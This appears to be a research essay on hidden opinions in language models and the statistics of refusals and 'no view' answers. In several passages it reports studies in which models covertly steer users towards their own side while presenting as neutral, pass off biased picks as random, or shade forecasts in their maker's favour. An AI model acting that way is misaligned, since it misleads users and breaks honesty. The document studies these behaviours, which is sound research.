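If a model withholds a leaning, that leaning should still affect what it writes when nobody asks for its opinion. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Advising or Convincing?* by giving GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and three open-weight models 220 contested questions on public policy, moral dilemmas, manners, software choices and how far to trust AI.

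They first asked each model six times which of two positions it would take if it had to choose. In new conversations, they asked it to argue for one position, or presented a user who leaned towards one and wanted help thinking it through. Some of these users had only come across the question, while others had to make the decision themselves. They repeated each setup with the positions swapped.

The models' forced choices were more consistent than random guessing would produce. A model that guessed would have split three to three on about 31 percent of the questions, but even splits occurred in only 13 of 1,320 cases. A model that always picked the first position would also have split evenly, because the researchers balanced the order of the two positions.

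Two judge models then scored every reply from −4 to +4, where a positive score supports the side that the model had picked under forced choice. Let s₁ be the score when the user leans towards the model's side and s₂ the score when the user leans the other way. Then

pull towards the model's side = (s₁ + s₂)/2

pull towards the user's side = (s₁ − s₂)/2.

For example, Claude Sonnet 5 picked the view that it is acceptable to ask a friend how much rent they pay. Its reply to a user who agreed scored 1.5, and its reply to one who disagreed scored 2.0. The pull towards the model's side is 1.75 and the pull towards the user's is −0.25, so the user's opinion made little difference here.

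When the task was to argue for a given position, all six models did so at nearly full strength, with almost no trace of their own side. In advice they behaved very differently from one another. These are the average results on public policy when the user had merely come across the question:

| Model | Strength of forced choice (out of 4) | Pull towards the model's side | Pull towards the user's side | Replies with no verdict |
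|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 3.37 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 2.84 | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.69 | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.76 | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.96 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3.03 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

The pull towards the model's side was clearly above zero for every model except Muse, though small for all but Grok. It would have averaged about zero if forced choice had produced arbitrary answers, so forced choice detects a leaning that affects other outputs, at least in most of these models. The pull was more than four times as strong on moral dilemmas as on policy.

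Across all five subjects, 46 percent of replies criticised only the user's position when the user disagreed with the model's forced choice, compared with 16 percent when the user agreed. Of the replies that criticised only the user's position, 85 percent never stated a view as the model's own.

Pradhan and colleagues call this covert steering, but some of it was quite open. Whichever way the user leaned on cancelling student debt, Grok's replies began with "No." A user can easily tell which side that supports, even if Grok doesn't present it as an opinion. The word "covert" fits the advice on rent better, where Sonnet promised to test the user's view and then moved both users towards the same conclusion. Overall, though, Sonnet was the most open of the six models, stating a view of its own in 42 percent of its critical replies.

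Sonnet and Muse look almost the same in the last column of the table, but when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73 percent of the policy questions and Sonnet on 4 percent. Pradhan and colleagues conclude that Muse conceals strong views while Sonnet withholds weak ones. The pull figures make me doubt their conclusion about Muse.

Sonnet's weak choices had a small but measurable effect on its policy advice, but Muse's strong ones had none that the study could detect. Muse may keep its views out of its advice, or the forced choice may have created positions that Muse doesn't otherwise have.

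The study is also limited because it used a single English template for each kind of conversation, the users always stated a leaning, and nobody checked the judge models' scores against human ones. Some of the questions also have a fairly good answer. For example, when users ask whether to stand up while a plane is still taxiing, a model that tells all of them to stay seated is giving sound advice. This is a problem for showing undue influence, but much less of one for showing that the model has a view.

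In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) found a similar influence even when the user had explicitly asked for a random choice. They asked models which leisure activities they preferred. In separate conversations, a user who couldn't decide between two activities asked the model to pick one at random. The GPT and Gemini models and some of the Claude models tended to pick the activities they had said they preferred, and mostly presented the choice as random. They remained biased even with access to a clock they could have used to randomise.

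In another test by Betley and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would burst when the user was thinking of investing in Anthropic, which makes Claude, than when the user was thinking of investing in OpenAI. This is weaker evidence that a stated view influences other outputs, because they inferred the preference for Anthropic from the biased answers, whereas in the leisure test they measured the preference separately.

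### Looking inside the network

Researchers can also look for a leaning in a model's internal activity. Pradhan and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's activations, to tell whether the position in a prompt matched the model's forced choice. Ministral followed the user's leaning on policy almost completely, yet the probe identified Ministral's own side with 88 percent accuracy, against a baseline of 53 percent. A probe might manage this by recognising left-leaning statements, if Ministral usually picked those, but this is less likely because probes trained on some subjects also worked on others.

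The researchers then added a pattern to the activations that pushed against the model's own side. Qwen's average score in the conversations about a user's leaning fell from +1.29 to −1.76, so its replies favoured the opposite side. A random pattern of the same strength had almost no effect. The probes were least accurate at identifying Muse's side, and Muse barely shifted when the researchers added the pattern only in conversations where the user disagreed with it.

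However, deleting the pattern left the replies unchanged. If the pattern made the advice lean, deleting it should have weakened the lean. Pradhan and colleagues suggest that the network stores the same signal in more than one place, which is possible. For now, the experiment shows that this pattern can change a model's advice, but not that the advice normally depends on it.

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The raw model continued "Medicare for All would" with "be a disaster for the American people", and "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege". The assistant version gave balanced overviews. Tam argues that the left-wing lean in many political tests may come from forcing models to pick a side. The high rates of neutral answers in *Mind the Gap* fit this explanation.

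Tam also argues that the assistant's neutrality hides partisan structure that training left intact. The main evidence is a probe that separates tweets by Republican and Democratic members of Congress very well. But a model can recognise partisan language without favouring a party, as a political reporter can. The raw model's continuations don't point to a hidden leaning either, because it argued from the right on health care and from the left on abortion. It seems to have continued in whatever voice the opening words suggested.

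Tam's second piece of evidence is that adding a partisan pattern to the activations changed the partisan score equally in both versions, though only the raw model's text became partisan. Adding the same vector always changes this kind of score by the same amount, so the equal change is not evidence about what the training left in place. The difference in the text is more informative, and suggests that the assistant's balanced style is hard to change in this way.

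### The same model in different settings

Giving a model a role can change some of its answers but not others. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave eight models a questionnaire on whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive, and a forced-choice survey on subjects such as human nature and authority. Without a role, each model's ratings of the world varied little over ten runs. Adding "You are a philosopher" didn't affect those ratings, but it moved the survey answers towards a spiritual view of reality, and adding "You are a tax accountant" moved them towards respect for hierarchy.

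They also compared a raw and an assistant version of Llama 3.1 70B. The assistant version rated the world as significantly less good, less safe and less alive. Training can therefore change a model's leanings as well as teach it not to state them, so a raw model's answers aren't a reliable guide to what its assistant version might be withholding.

In *PoliticsBench* (2026), models played political roles through several stages of a scenario. They were noncommittal on many topics but generally became more committed in later stages. Grok and one Qwen model were highly committed from the start. The role-play may have brought out leanings the models already had. But their answers also became less robust to paraphrasing as the scenario went on, which fits better with the role-play having created those leanings.

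A model's reported position can also differ from how it behaves in a conversation. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, ran 480 debates about whether human activity is the main cause of climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. After each of 20 rounds, both debaters rated their position from 0 to 6 in a separate request. The researchers also calculated each debater's position from the debate. It started at the debater's first rating, then moved one point towards the opponent when the debater accepted an argument and one point away when the debater rejected one.

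The two measures matched exactly in about a third of the turns and differed by roughly 1.4 points on average. Part of this gap comes from the method, which counted every accepted argument as a full step towards the other side. The debaters accepted about nine arguments in ten, but a debater who accepts that the climate also changed before humans existed hasn't necessarily become less sure of what is changing it now. The question is also largely factual, so the result may not carry over to moral disagreements. Still, a rating taken outside a conversation is a poor substitute for observing what the model concedes in one.

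### Bills that don't exist

Survey researchers found that about a third of people would take a side on an invented "Public Affairs Act". Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for language models, although it would be inexpensive to run. A researcher could mix invented bills with real ones, make the model take a side on each, and then repeat the questions with different wording. If the model's answers about invented bills were as stable as its answers about real ones, stable answers to forced-choice questions would be very poor evidence that a model has a view.

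The researcher would need many names for the invented bills, because a model could guess what a bill does from its name, as people did with the Monetary Control Act. Asking for advice on the bills in separate conversations would also help. A model that opposed an invented bill under forced choice, and then steered users away from it, would probably be applying a broader attitude, such as a distrust of new regulation.

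The closest evidence so far is how consistently models answered Hosseini and colleagues' undetermined questions about fruit baskets. A model could be just as consistent about a bill that doesn't exist by following a rule of thumb, such as supporting any bill with a pleasant name.

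## When is "no view" missing data, and can the missing judgment be estimated?

"No view" is missing data only if the model has a judgment it doesn't state. If a model leans towards legal abortion but doesn't say so, its verdict is a missing value, and statisticians have methods for estimating missing values. If the model has no leaning, any number a researcher fills in is made up. Both cases seem to occur. Even when a hidden verdict exists, estimating it requires an assumption about why the model didn't answer, and researchers can't confirm that assumption from the answers the model did give.

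Whether a missing judgment needs to be estimated also depends on which judgment the researcher wants. A researcher who wants to know which side the model would pick if it had to can nearly always find out by rerunning the prompt as a forced choice. Statistical estimation is for judgments that asking again won't reveal, such as the one the model would have given this user, in this conversation, if it hadn't abstained.

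The political scientist Martin Kroh raised the same issue about survey respondents in *Taking "Don't Knows" as Valid Responses* (2006). He argues that people often say "don't know" because the question doesn't apply to them, so no answer is missing. Someone who has never heard of a political party, for example, has no hidden rating of it. The usual methods for estimating missing answers would still give this person a rating, but it would describe a hypothetical world where everyone has an opinion.

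Kroh's alternative fills such gaps with random values, several times over. The person's other answers stay in the analysis, but the made-up rating has no systematic relation to them. This weakens any correlation between, say, income and ratings of the party. The weaker correlation is arguably correct if many people in the sample have no opinion of the party.

### Why an answer is missing

Donald Rubin distinguished three kinds of missing data in 1976. Suppose an assistant has 200 conversations about abortion, 100 with conservative users and 100 with liberal users. If it always answered, it would support legal abortion in 40 of the conversations with conservatives and 80 of those with liberals, or 60 percent overall.

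A server fault might delete a random quarter of the replies. The deleted replies are missing completely at random, and the remaining ones still give about 60 percent.

The assistant might instead refuse half the conservatives and a tenth of the liberals, regardless of what it would have told them. Statisticians call this missing at random, even though the refusals follow a pattern, because the pattern depends only on things the researcher can observe, here the user's politics. The raw share of supportive answers rises to 66 percent because liberals supply most of the answers, but giving the two groups equal weight brings it back to 60 percent.

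Finally, the assistant might withhold half of its verdicts against legal abortion and none of those in favour. Whether an answer is missing then depends on the verdict itself, so the answers are missing not at random and equal weighting doesn't help.

| Kind of missingness | Support among answers to conservatives | Support among answers to liberals | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 40 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 60% |
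| Completely at random | about 30 of 75 | about 60 of 75 | about 60% |
| At random | 20 of 50 | 72 of 90 | 60% |
| Not at random | 40 of 70 | 80 of 90 | 73% |

Rubin called the first two kinds ignorable, meaning that a researcher can get valid results without modelling why the values are missing. But a researcher who sees the last row can't tell which kind it is. An assistant that really supported legal abortion 57 percent of the time with conservatives and 89 percent with liberals, and refused some of each at random, would produce the same numbers. Geert Molenberghs and colleagues proved in 2008 that for every model in which data are missing not at random, there is one in which they are missing at random that fits the observed data equally well.

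### Filling the gaps several times

The standard remedy for ignorable gaps is multiple imputation, which Rubin also developed. It works like this:

1. Use the complete cases to build a model that predicts the missing answer from everything else known about the respondent.
2. Vary the model's parameters at random, within the range that the data allow.
3. Fill each gap with a random draw from the model's predictions, not with its single best guess.
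4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 to get several completed datasets, often five or more.
5. Analyse each dataset as if it had no gaps, then combine the results.

The combined estimate is the average of the separate ones. Its uncertainty has two parts. Let W be the average squared standard error within the datasets, B the variance of the estimates between them, and m the number of datasets. Then

total variance = W + (1 + 1/m)B.

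Suppose five completed datasets put support for a policy at 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60 percent, each with a standard error of 5 points. The combined estimate is their average, 50 percent. The variance within datasets, W, is 25, and the variance between them, B, is 62.5. The total variance is therefore 25 + 1.2 × 62.5 = 100, which gives a standard error of 10 points. A researcher who filled the gaps only once would have reported a standard error of only 5 points, because that method treats the filled-in answers as real ones.

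Step 3 uses random draws because best guesses would hide disagreement. If 70 percent of people with a certain background favour a policy, guessing "favour" for everyone with that background is right 70 percent of the time, while drawing answers at random in 70/30 proportions is right only 58 percent of the time. But guessing "favour" for everyone eliminates the 30 percent who disagree.

In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models*, Holtdirk, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can fill in missing survey answers. They took 140 opinion questions from Pew surveys, sampled 500 people for each, hid half of the answers and filled them in using various methods. They then estimated how strongly each opinion was related to political ideology and checked whether the 95 percent confidence interval contained the true value, as it should 95 percent of the time.

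| Method | Completely at random | At random | Not at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop people with a missing answer | 95.7% | 91.4% | 88.6% |
| Standard multiple imputation | 95.7% | 95.4% | 88.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b, shown 100 similar people | 90.6% | 88.2% | 87.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, shown no examples | 76.3% | 65.1% | 77.8% |

Standard imputation works as intended only when its assumption holds. The language model at best performed about as well, and it used 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. A method's accuracy in predicting individual answers was also a poor guide to how well it imputed missing ones.

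Dropping people does surprisingly well in the last column, but this depends on the analysis. When missingness depends only on the opinion, and a linear regression uses that opinion to predict ideology, dropping incomplete cases leaves the slope unbiased. It would still bias the average opinion, which most value benchmarks report.

### The Slovenian plebiscite

On December 23, 1990, Slovenians voted on independence from Yugoslavia. Independence needed a majority of all eligible voters, so not voting counted as a "no". In the weeks before, the Slovenian Public Opinion survey had asked 2,074 people whether they favoured independence, whether they favoured secession from Yugoslavia, and whether they would vote. Many said "don't know" to at least one question.

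Rubin, Stern and Vehovar (1995), in *Handling "Don't Know" Survey Responses*, treated these answers as missing data. The precondition holds here better than in almost any other opinion survey. However undecided people were in November, each of them would either cast a "yes" vote or not, and the law left no third outcome. These were the answers to two of the questions:

| | For independence | Against | Don't know |
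|---|---|---|---|
| Will vote | 1,439 | 78 | 159 |
| Won't vote | 16 | 16 | 32 |
| Don't know | 144 | 54 | 136 |

The estimates of the "yes" share differed widely, but the vote itself later provided the correct answer:

| Treatment of "don't know" | Share of all eligible voters voting "yes" |
|---|---|
| Count only people sure to vote "yes" | 69.4% |
| Drop anyone unsure on either question | 92.9% |
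| Missing at random, using two questions | 89.2% |
| Missing at random, using all three questions | 88.3% |
| Missing not at random, depending on the hidden answer | 78.2% |
| Actual result | 88.5% |

Dropping the "don't knows", the most common practice, gives a higher "yes" share than the survey answers allow. Under the plebiscite's rules, the answers of 196 people already made them a "no", so the "yes" share of the sample couldn't exceed 90.5 percent. Dropping incomplete answers discarded 86 of these people, such as those who would stay home but hadn't decided about independence.

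The third question helped because answers to it predict the missing answers about independence. Among likely voters who answered the independence question, 99 percent of those who favoured secession also favoured independence, compared with 70 percent of those who opposed secession. A "don't know" about independence is therefore almost certainly a "yes" if the voter favoured secession, but much less certain to be one if the voter opposed it.

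Rubin, Stern and Vehovar concluded from the close match that "missing at random" may be a reasonable assumption in similar surveys. The match is impressive, but it is a single case, and some people probably changed their minds between the survey and the vote.

Molenberghs, Kenward and Goetghebeur (2001) were more sceptical in *Sensitivity Analysis for Incomplete Contingency Tables*. They modelled the missing answers in the two-question table in nine ways. Four of the models fitted the table equally well but put the "yes" share at about 74, 76, 82 and 87 percent.

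It's possible to see where such a gap comes from. Assume that whether people answer the independence question depends only on which side they are on. For every supporter who answered, let there be b₁ supporters who said "don't know", and define b₂ in the same way for opponents. The first two rows of the table then give

1,439b₁ + 78b₂ = 159

16b₁ + 16b₂ = 32.

The solution is b₁ ≈ 0.002 and b₂ ≈ 2, which means that hardly any supporters said "don't know", while two opponents said it for every opponent who answered. Nearly all of the undecided are therefore counted as opponents, and the estimate falls to 74 or 76 percent, depending on the assumption about the attendance question. This result depends heavily on the 64 people who planned to stay home, half of whom gave no view on independence. An equally good explanation is that people who don't intend to vote haven't bothered to decide, which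 leads to an estimate of 82 or 87 percent.

Molenberghs and colleagues therefore recommended reporting a range. In one version, they left free a missingness parameter that the data can't determine, and found that the "yes" share could be anywhere from 76.2 to 89.3 percent, a range that includes the actual result. The uncertainty hardly mattered in practice, because even the lowest figure in any version, 69.4 percent, was far above the majority that independence needed.

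### The worst case

Ranges like this don't require a statistical model. In the earlier example with ten questions, an AI model gives four verdicts that add up to 2 and no view on the other six. If all six hidden verdicts were −1, the total would be −4 and the mean −0.4. If all six were +1, the total would be 8 and the mean 0.8. Whatever the hidden verdicts are, the mean for all ten questions lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

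Economists associate such worst-case bounds with Charles Manski. The width of the bounds is the length of the scale times the share of missing answers, here 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. Asking more questions doesn't narrow the bounds unless the model answers a larger share of them.

The original range holds even if there is no verdict behind some of the six answers. If only four have one, the mean over the eight questions with a verdict lies between −0.25 and 0.75, which is inside the original range. The midpoint-coded score of 0.2 is the exact centre of the original range, so midpoint coding amounts to reporting the middle of the possible values as if it were a measurement.

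Timoneda computed worst-case bounds for each assistant's slope, which measures how far it adapts to the user. On abortion, GPT-5.5's slope is 0.79, with bounds of 0.32 to 1.08. It answered often enough that its slope would stay above zero whatever verdicts it withheld. DeepSeek has a larger slope, 1.53, but its bounds run from −2.04 to 2.76, so its answers alone can't rule out that it would have pushed back against its users in the conversations where it refused. Gemma never answered, so its bounds are −3 to 3, the steepest slopes the scale allows.

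DeepSeek's bounds on abortion are this wide because it refused 76 percent of the time. On Catalan independence it refused 35 percent of the time, and its slope of 2.25 has bounds of 0.69 to 2.44. Both bounds are above zero, so the conclusion that it adapts to users on that subject needs no assumption about the refusals.

### Lee's narrower bounds

The worst case is often implausible. For DeepSeek to score at the bottom of its range on abortion, the answers it withheld from liberals would have to call for a total ban, and those it withheld from conservatives would have to support abortion without limits. David Lee showed in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2009) how to narrow such bounds by adding one assumption.

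Lee was studying Job Corps, an American job-training programme. Places were assigned at random, but researchers only observe wages for people who have jobs, and training can affect who has one. The employed people in the two groups may therefore differ in more than their training. Lee estimated the effect only for people who would have a job with or without the training, as *Nonparametric Estimation of Truncated Conditional Expectation Functions* (2021) explains. *Generalized Lee Bounds* (2020) formally states the key assumption, monotonicity, which is that anyone who would be employed without training would also be employed with it.

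In Timoneda's study, the user's politics correspond to training, getting an answer to having a job, and the verdict to the wage. DeepSeek answered strong conservatives about 16 percent of the time and strong liberals about 26 percent. Monotonicity here means that DeepSeek would also answer a liberal in any conversation where it would answer a conservative. If this holds, about 16 of every 100 conversations would get an answer whether the user was conservative or liberal, and about ten more would get one only if the user was liberal.

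Nobody knows which of the 26 answers to liberals are the extra ten. Removing the ten highest scores gives the lowest possible average for the other 16, and removing the ten lowest gives the highest. Subtracting the average for conservatives from each of these averages gives the lower and upper bounds. The table shows the results for the difference between strong liberals and strong conservatives on the ten-point abortion scale.

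| Assistant | Worst-case bounds | Lee bounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.47 to 4.89 | 3.53 to 3.66 |
| DeepSeek | −6.26 to 9.51 | 7.77 to 8.39 |
| Grok | −7.67 to 8.58 | 3.32 to 4.61 |
| Mistral | −7.11 to 8.88 | 1.15 to 2.19 |
| Claude | −7.95 to 8.13 | −0.43 to 4.57 |

Claude answered conservatives more often, so the assumption is reversed and the trimming applies to its answers to conservatives instead. Its Lee bounds include zero, so the user's politics may not affect its verdicts at all, although they clearly affect how often it gives one.

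The narrow bounds apply only to conversations that would get an answer with either kind of user, about 16 percent of the total for DeepSeek. They give no information about what is behind the other refusals, so they can't be used to fill in the missing verdicts for an overall score.

Monotonicity is also a strong assumption. *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests* (2023) reanalyzes Lee's Job Corps data and finds that the assumption fails there. Under a weaker version of the assumption, the basic bounds become much wider and include zero, although a more refined method still gives informative bounds. *Robustify and Tighten the Lee Bounds* (2023) gives an example in which the true effect is zero but a small departure from monotonicity makes Lee's bounds misleading. Allowing for the departure widens the bounds to between −0.04 and 1.53, which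 does include zero.

Timoneda's evidence for monotonicity is that each assistant answered one side more often overall, which is consistent with the assumption but doesn't establish it. If DeepSeek's inclination on abortion varied at random between conversations, regardless of who was asking, and it answered only when that inclination suited the user, conservatives would hear only verdicts against abortion and liberals only verdicts in favour. The Lee bounds would then show an enormous gap, even though DeepSeek never changed a verdict to please anyone.

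We can't rule out selective answering as an explanation from the answers to the direct question alone, but the lean in DeepSeek's earlier replies makes it unlikely. DeepSeek replied to every user at that stage, so selective answering can't have caused that earlier lean.

### Modelling the silence separately

A two-stage statistical model treats whether an AI model answers and which way it answers as separate outcomes. In the ten-question example, the AI model answers with probability 0.4 and, if it answers, agrees with probability 0.75. It therefore agrees with 30 percent of all statements, disagrees with 10 percent and gives no view on 60 percent.

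Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, built such a model with item response theory, a statistical method used in many standardised tests. They wrote 105 statements on American economic and social issues and collected open-ended replies from GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B, both now far less capable than newer models. They tested each in its original form and in versions they had trained to be liberal or conservative. Another language model then labelled each reply as strongly agree, agree, disagree, strongly disagree or "prefer not to answer".

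The first stage estimates the probability that a model avoids statement i:

P(no answer) = exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ)) / (1 + exp(αᵢ(θ − βᵢ))).

Here θ describes the model, and βᵢ is the value of θ at which a model is as likely to avoid the statement as to answer it. The parameter αᵢ measures how sharply the statement separates models on either side of that point. The formula in the paper has a minus sign in the denominator where this one has a plus, which must be a misprint. If αᵢ is 1 and θ is one unit above βᵢ, the printed formula gives −1.58, which is impossible for a probability, while the correct one gives 0.73. The second stage uses only the replies that took a side to estimate where each model falls between left and right, without assuming that the four answers are equally spaced. Its printed formula has the same wrong sign.

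Wachter and colleagues conclude that off-the-shelf models often avoid ideological questions rather than show bias. This conclusion is harder to assess because their labels don't include a neutral category. They omitted one because people use the middle of a scale in ambiguous ways. A reply that defends a compromise therefore has to be labelled as mild agreement, mild disagreement or a preference not to answer. If the labelling model often assigned the last of these, some of the replies counted as avoidance may express moderate positions.

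The sample is also small for learning how models differ, because the 630 replies to each statement come from only six models. Collecting 105 replies from each model doesn't make up for having so few models.

Fitting separate stages for whether an AI model answers and which side it takes doesn't recover the missing verdicts either. The second stage describes only the answers given, just as if the refusals had been dropped. The economist James Heckman's selection model allows the two stages to be related, so an AI model's reluctance to answer can provide information about what it would have said. To work well, this method needs a variable that affects whether the AI model answers but not which side it takes. Pressing for a direct answer may not meet this requirement, because pressure can also change the verdict.

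### Refusals have a direction

*Clash of Languages* gives good evidence that refusals are not missing completely at random. If they were, dropping them would only reduce precision somewhat. The researchers asked eleven models to write news articles, editorials and other texts for, against and neutrally about 14 topics, such as immigration and gender equality, in 16 languages. They checked possible refusals by hand and confirmed 790 among about 74,000 replies. The models declined to write the case against a position 554 times and the case for it 194 times, a ratio of 2.86 to one.

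Three models produced 84 percent of the refusals, so the ratio mostly reflects those three. Qwen-Plus was the most lopsided of them, with 90 refusals to argue against and seven to argue for. But every model with more than two refusals refused to argue against more often than it refused to argue for. "Against" has no fixed political meaning here, since it covers opposition to defence operations as well as to environmental policies.

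These were refusals to write a text, not to give a verdict. The researchers had assigned the side, so they could see which side was missing and adjust for it. The same kind of refusals would be harder to adjust for in a test where the model chooses its own side. A model that writes in favour of gender equality policies but refuses to write against them will give its supportive verdicts and leave out its critical ones, so the critical verdicts will be missing not at random.

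The study also shows that handling a few refusals by exclusion can remove much of the data. Only about 1 percent of the replies were refusals, but dropping each model's results for any combination of language and topic in which it had refused removed 13.6 percent of the results. Dropping a combination for all 11 models if any one of them had refused removed 71 percent. The main finding, that the language of the prompt matters more than the choice of model, still held under the milder rule. The stricter rule left too little data for a fair comparison.

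### What benchmarks do now

Most benchmarks exclude refusals. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) excludes them from its test of cultural values, in which 20 models choose between two courses of action in each scenario. It also runs a check that replaces each missing answer with the most common answer to that item, a method known as modal imputation.

Modal imputation, which replaces each missing reply with the most common answer, is a poor way to estimate a hidden verdict. Suppose 48 of 100 replies to a scenario choose A, 32 choose B and 20 are missing. Excluding the missing replies puts A at 60 percent. Modal imputation counts all 20 as A and gives 68 percent, which is also the upper worst-case bound. With only two options, it always gives the most common answer its highest possible share. This has some value as a stress test, but a full test would also count the missing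 replies as B, which puts A at 48 percent.

How one fills in missing replies should matter little on average in this benchmark, because only 1.8 percent of the English replies were missing. Almost all of those were blank or unreadable, and just 51 were explicit refusals. But the missing replies were unevenly spread across models. YandexGPT gave no usable answer to 11 of the 225 scenarios, so its overall score could move by about 5 percentage points depending on the method, which may be enough to change its rank among models with similar scores.

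Other researchers drop whole questions. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* compares ten models with respondents to the European Social Survey and keeps only the questions that every model answered. This is fairer than comparing models on different questions, but it removes eight questions, mostly on controversial topics or specific institutions. Four of the eight were also among those that people most often left unanswered. The remaining questions are therefore the ones on which models and people most often give a view. Dropping the eight questions had a modest effect on the scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, no model's agreement with the respondents changed by more than about 0.03, though GPT-5.2 rose from ninth place to seventh.

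Dropping whole models can distort the results more. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?*, Parikh, Cen and Podimata (2026) used models from 2024 to predict how voters would rate Kamala Harris and Donald Trump. The models were making forecasts rather than value judgments, but the missing-data problem is the same. The researchers left out models that refused or gave unusable answers, and all nine that remained for Harris overestimated how favourably voters saw her. The researchers warn that models that give a number may not be typical. Claude 3 Haiku declined to make a prediction for Harris but made one for Trump, so the comparison between the two candidates uses different sets of models.

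## How should a model say that it takes no side, and how should that be scored?

A model that takes no side should say why, because "I have no opinion" and "I'd rather not share my opinion" are different claims that can't both be true. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules on political opinions don't settle which one a model should use. The same reply can also lose points on a political test but be the only right answer on a test for prejudice. Researchers would do better to label each kind of no-view answer separately and report how often each occurs.

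### What developers ask for

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to understand people's intentions and values, not just their instructions. Under the new rules, a model can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). The request has to be explicit (林, 2026, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*), and the model shouldn't adopt a viewpoint because it guesses that the user would like it. An assistant that followed this rule would have a slope close to zero in Timoneda's study, where DeepSeek's verdicts on abortion moved a long way towards the user's side.

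The previous year's version set different defaults for different kinds of questions. OpenAI (2025) wanted the assistant to follow the evidence on factual questions and to chat casually about matters of taste, such as anchovy ice cream. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally present the laws, norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance", but it should clearly say that slavery and genocide are wrong.

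Most of the assistants in Timoneda's study behaved roughly like this. They gave opinions about pizza and condemned Nazism, but mostly abstained on abortion. Only OpenAI's own GPT-5.5 usually took a position on abortion too. That may not break the rule, because users can override this default and Timoneda's scripted users pressed for a direct answer.

It's unclear whether a direct question counts as asking the model to take a side. A request for an essay in favour of compulsory voting does, but someone who asks "Should voting be compulsory?" may want the model's opinion or only help thinking about it. Anthropic's rule against "unsolicited" political opinions doesn't settle whether such a question solicits one, and most benchmarks ask this kind of question. OpenAI's new Model Spec may not help much. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz judges it similar to the old one in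 philosophy and practice, and complains that many of its new examples are too easy to show what a model should do in difficult cases.

Anthropic hopes that Claude will be "rightly seen as fair and trustworthy by people across the political spectrum", according to a passage of its constitution quoted in *Two Surprising Things About Claude's Constitution*. It relies less on rules and generally prefers to cultivate good judgment, partly because a narrow rule can have broad effects. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping. A rule never to give a view on politics could have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested this.

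Written rules are also an imperfect guide to what models do. *SpecEval* (2025) measured how well models followed their developers' published rules, mainly using each developer's own models as judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent on Anthropic's rules and GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent on OpenAI's. OpenAI's models did comparatively well at presenting varied political opinions, but GPT-4.1 did worse at avoiding political manipulation. Both models are now old, but OpenAI says its current models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Model Spec either.

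### Having no view and not sharing one

The rules "without taking a stance" and "avoid offering unsolicited political opinions" govern what a model writes. A model can follow them whether it has no leaning or hides one. Neither rule, as worded, specifies whether the model should say that it has no view or that it is keeping its view to itself.

The difference between having no opinion and declining to share one matters for honesty. Pradhan and colleagues found that most of the models they tested gave advice that leaned towards the side they had picked under forced choice. If such a model says it has no opinion, users have less reason to check its advice for a slant. If it says "I'd rather not share my view", they at least know that there may be one. But a model with no leaning would mislead users by saying this, because it implies that the model has a view.

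The October 2025 Model Spec deals with a similar problem in its rules on confidential instructions. In one example, the assistant has been instructed never to use the word "delve", and a user asks whether its instructions include that word. The assistant may decline to answer, but it may not lie by saying "No". In another, a developer has told the assistant to use only metric units, and a user asks how far away the sun is in miles. The assistant should say that it can't answer in miles before giving the distance in kilometres, because silently switching units would mislead the user.

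Neither example concerns opinions, but it's hard to see why opinions should be exempt. If the same standard applies to them, a model with a leaning can decline to state it but must not deny having it. And when someone asks for a verdict and the model gives an overview of both sides, it should add that it won't pick one.

A model may not be able to tell whether it has a leaning, and even researchers who can examine its internal activity find this difficult. The safest wording therefore describes what the model is doing, as in "I don't take sides on abortion law, but here are the strongest arguments for each position." This can be true whether or not the model has a leaning, as long as the summary that follows is fair. If the model takes no side because of its developer's policy, it can say so.

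Other answers that give no view need different wording. A model whose answer depends on the circumstances should name them. A model that has weighed the arguments without reaching a conclusion can say what it finds hard to decide. A model that declines a request should say which part it is declining, so that the user doesn't mistake the refusal for a balanced opinion.

### Approval from both sides

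People on opposite sides of an issue may still agree on what a good answer looks like. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition of neutrality on this idea, borrowed partly from conflict mediation, where a mediator must keep both parties' trust.

Let s₁ be a reply's average approval from one side and s₂ its average approval from the other. A reply is on the Pareto frontier if no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's. The neutral reply is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap, |s₁ − s₂|. Stray and colleagues call this point maximum equal approval.

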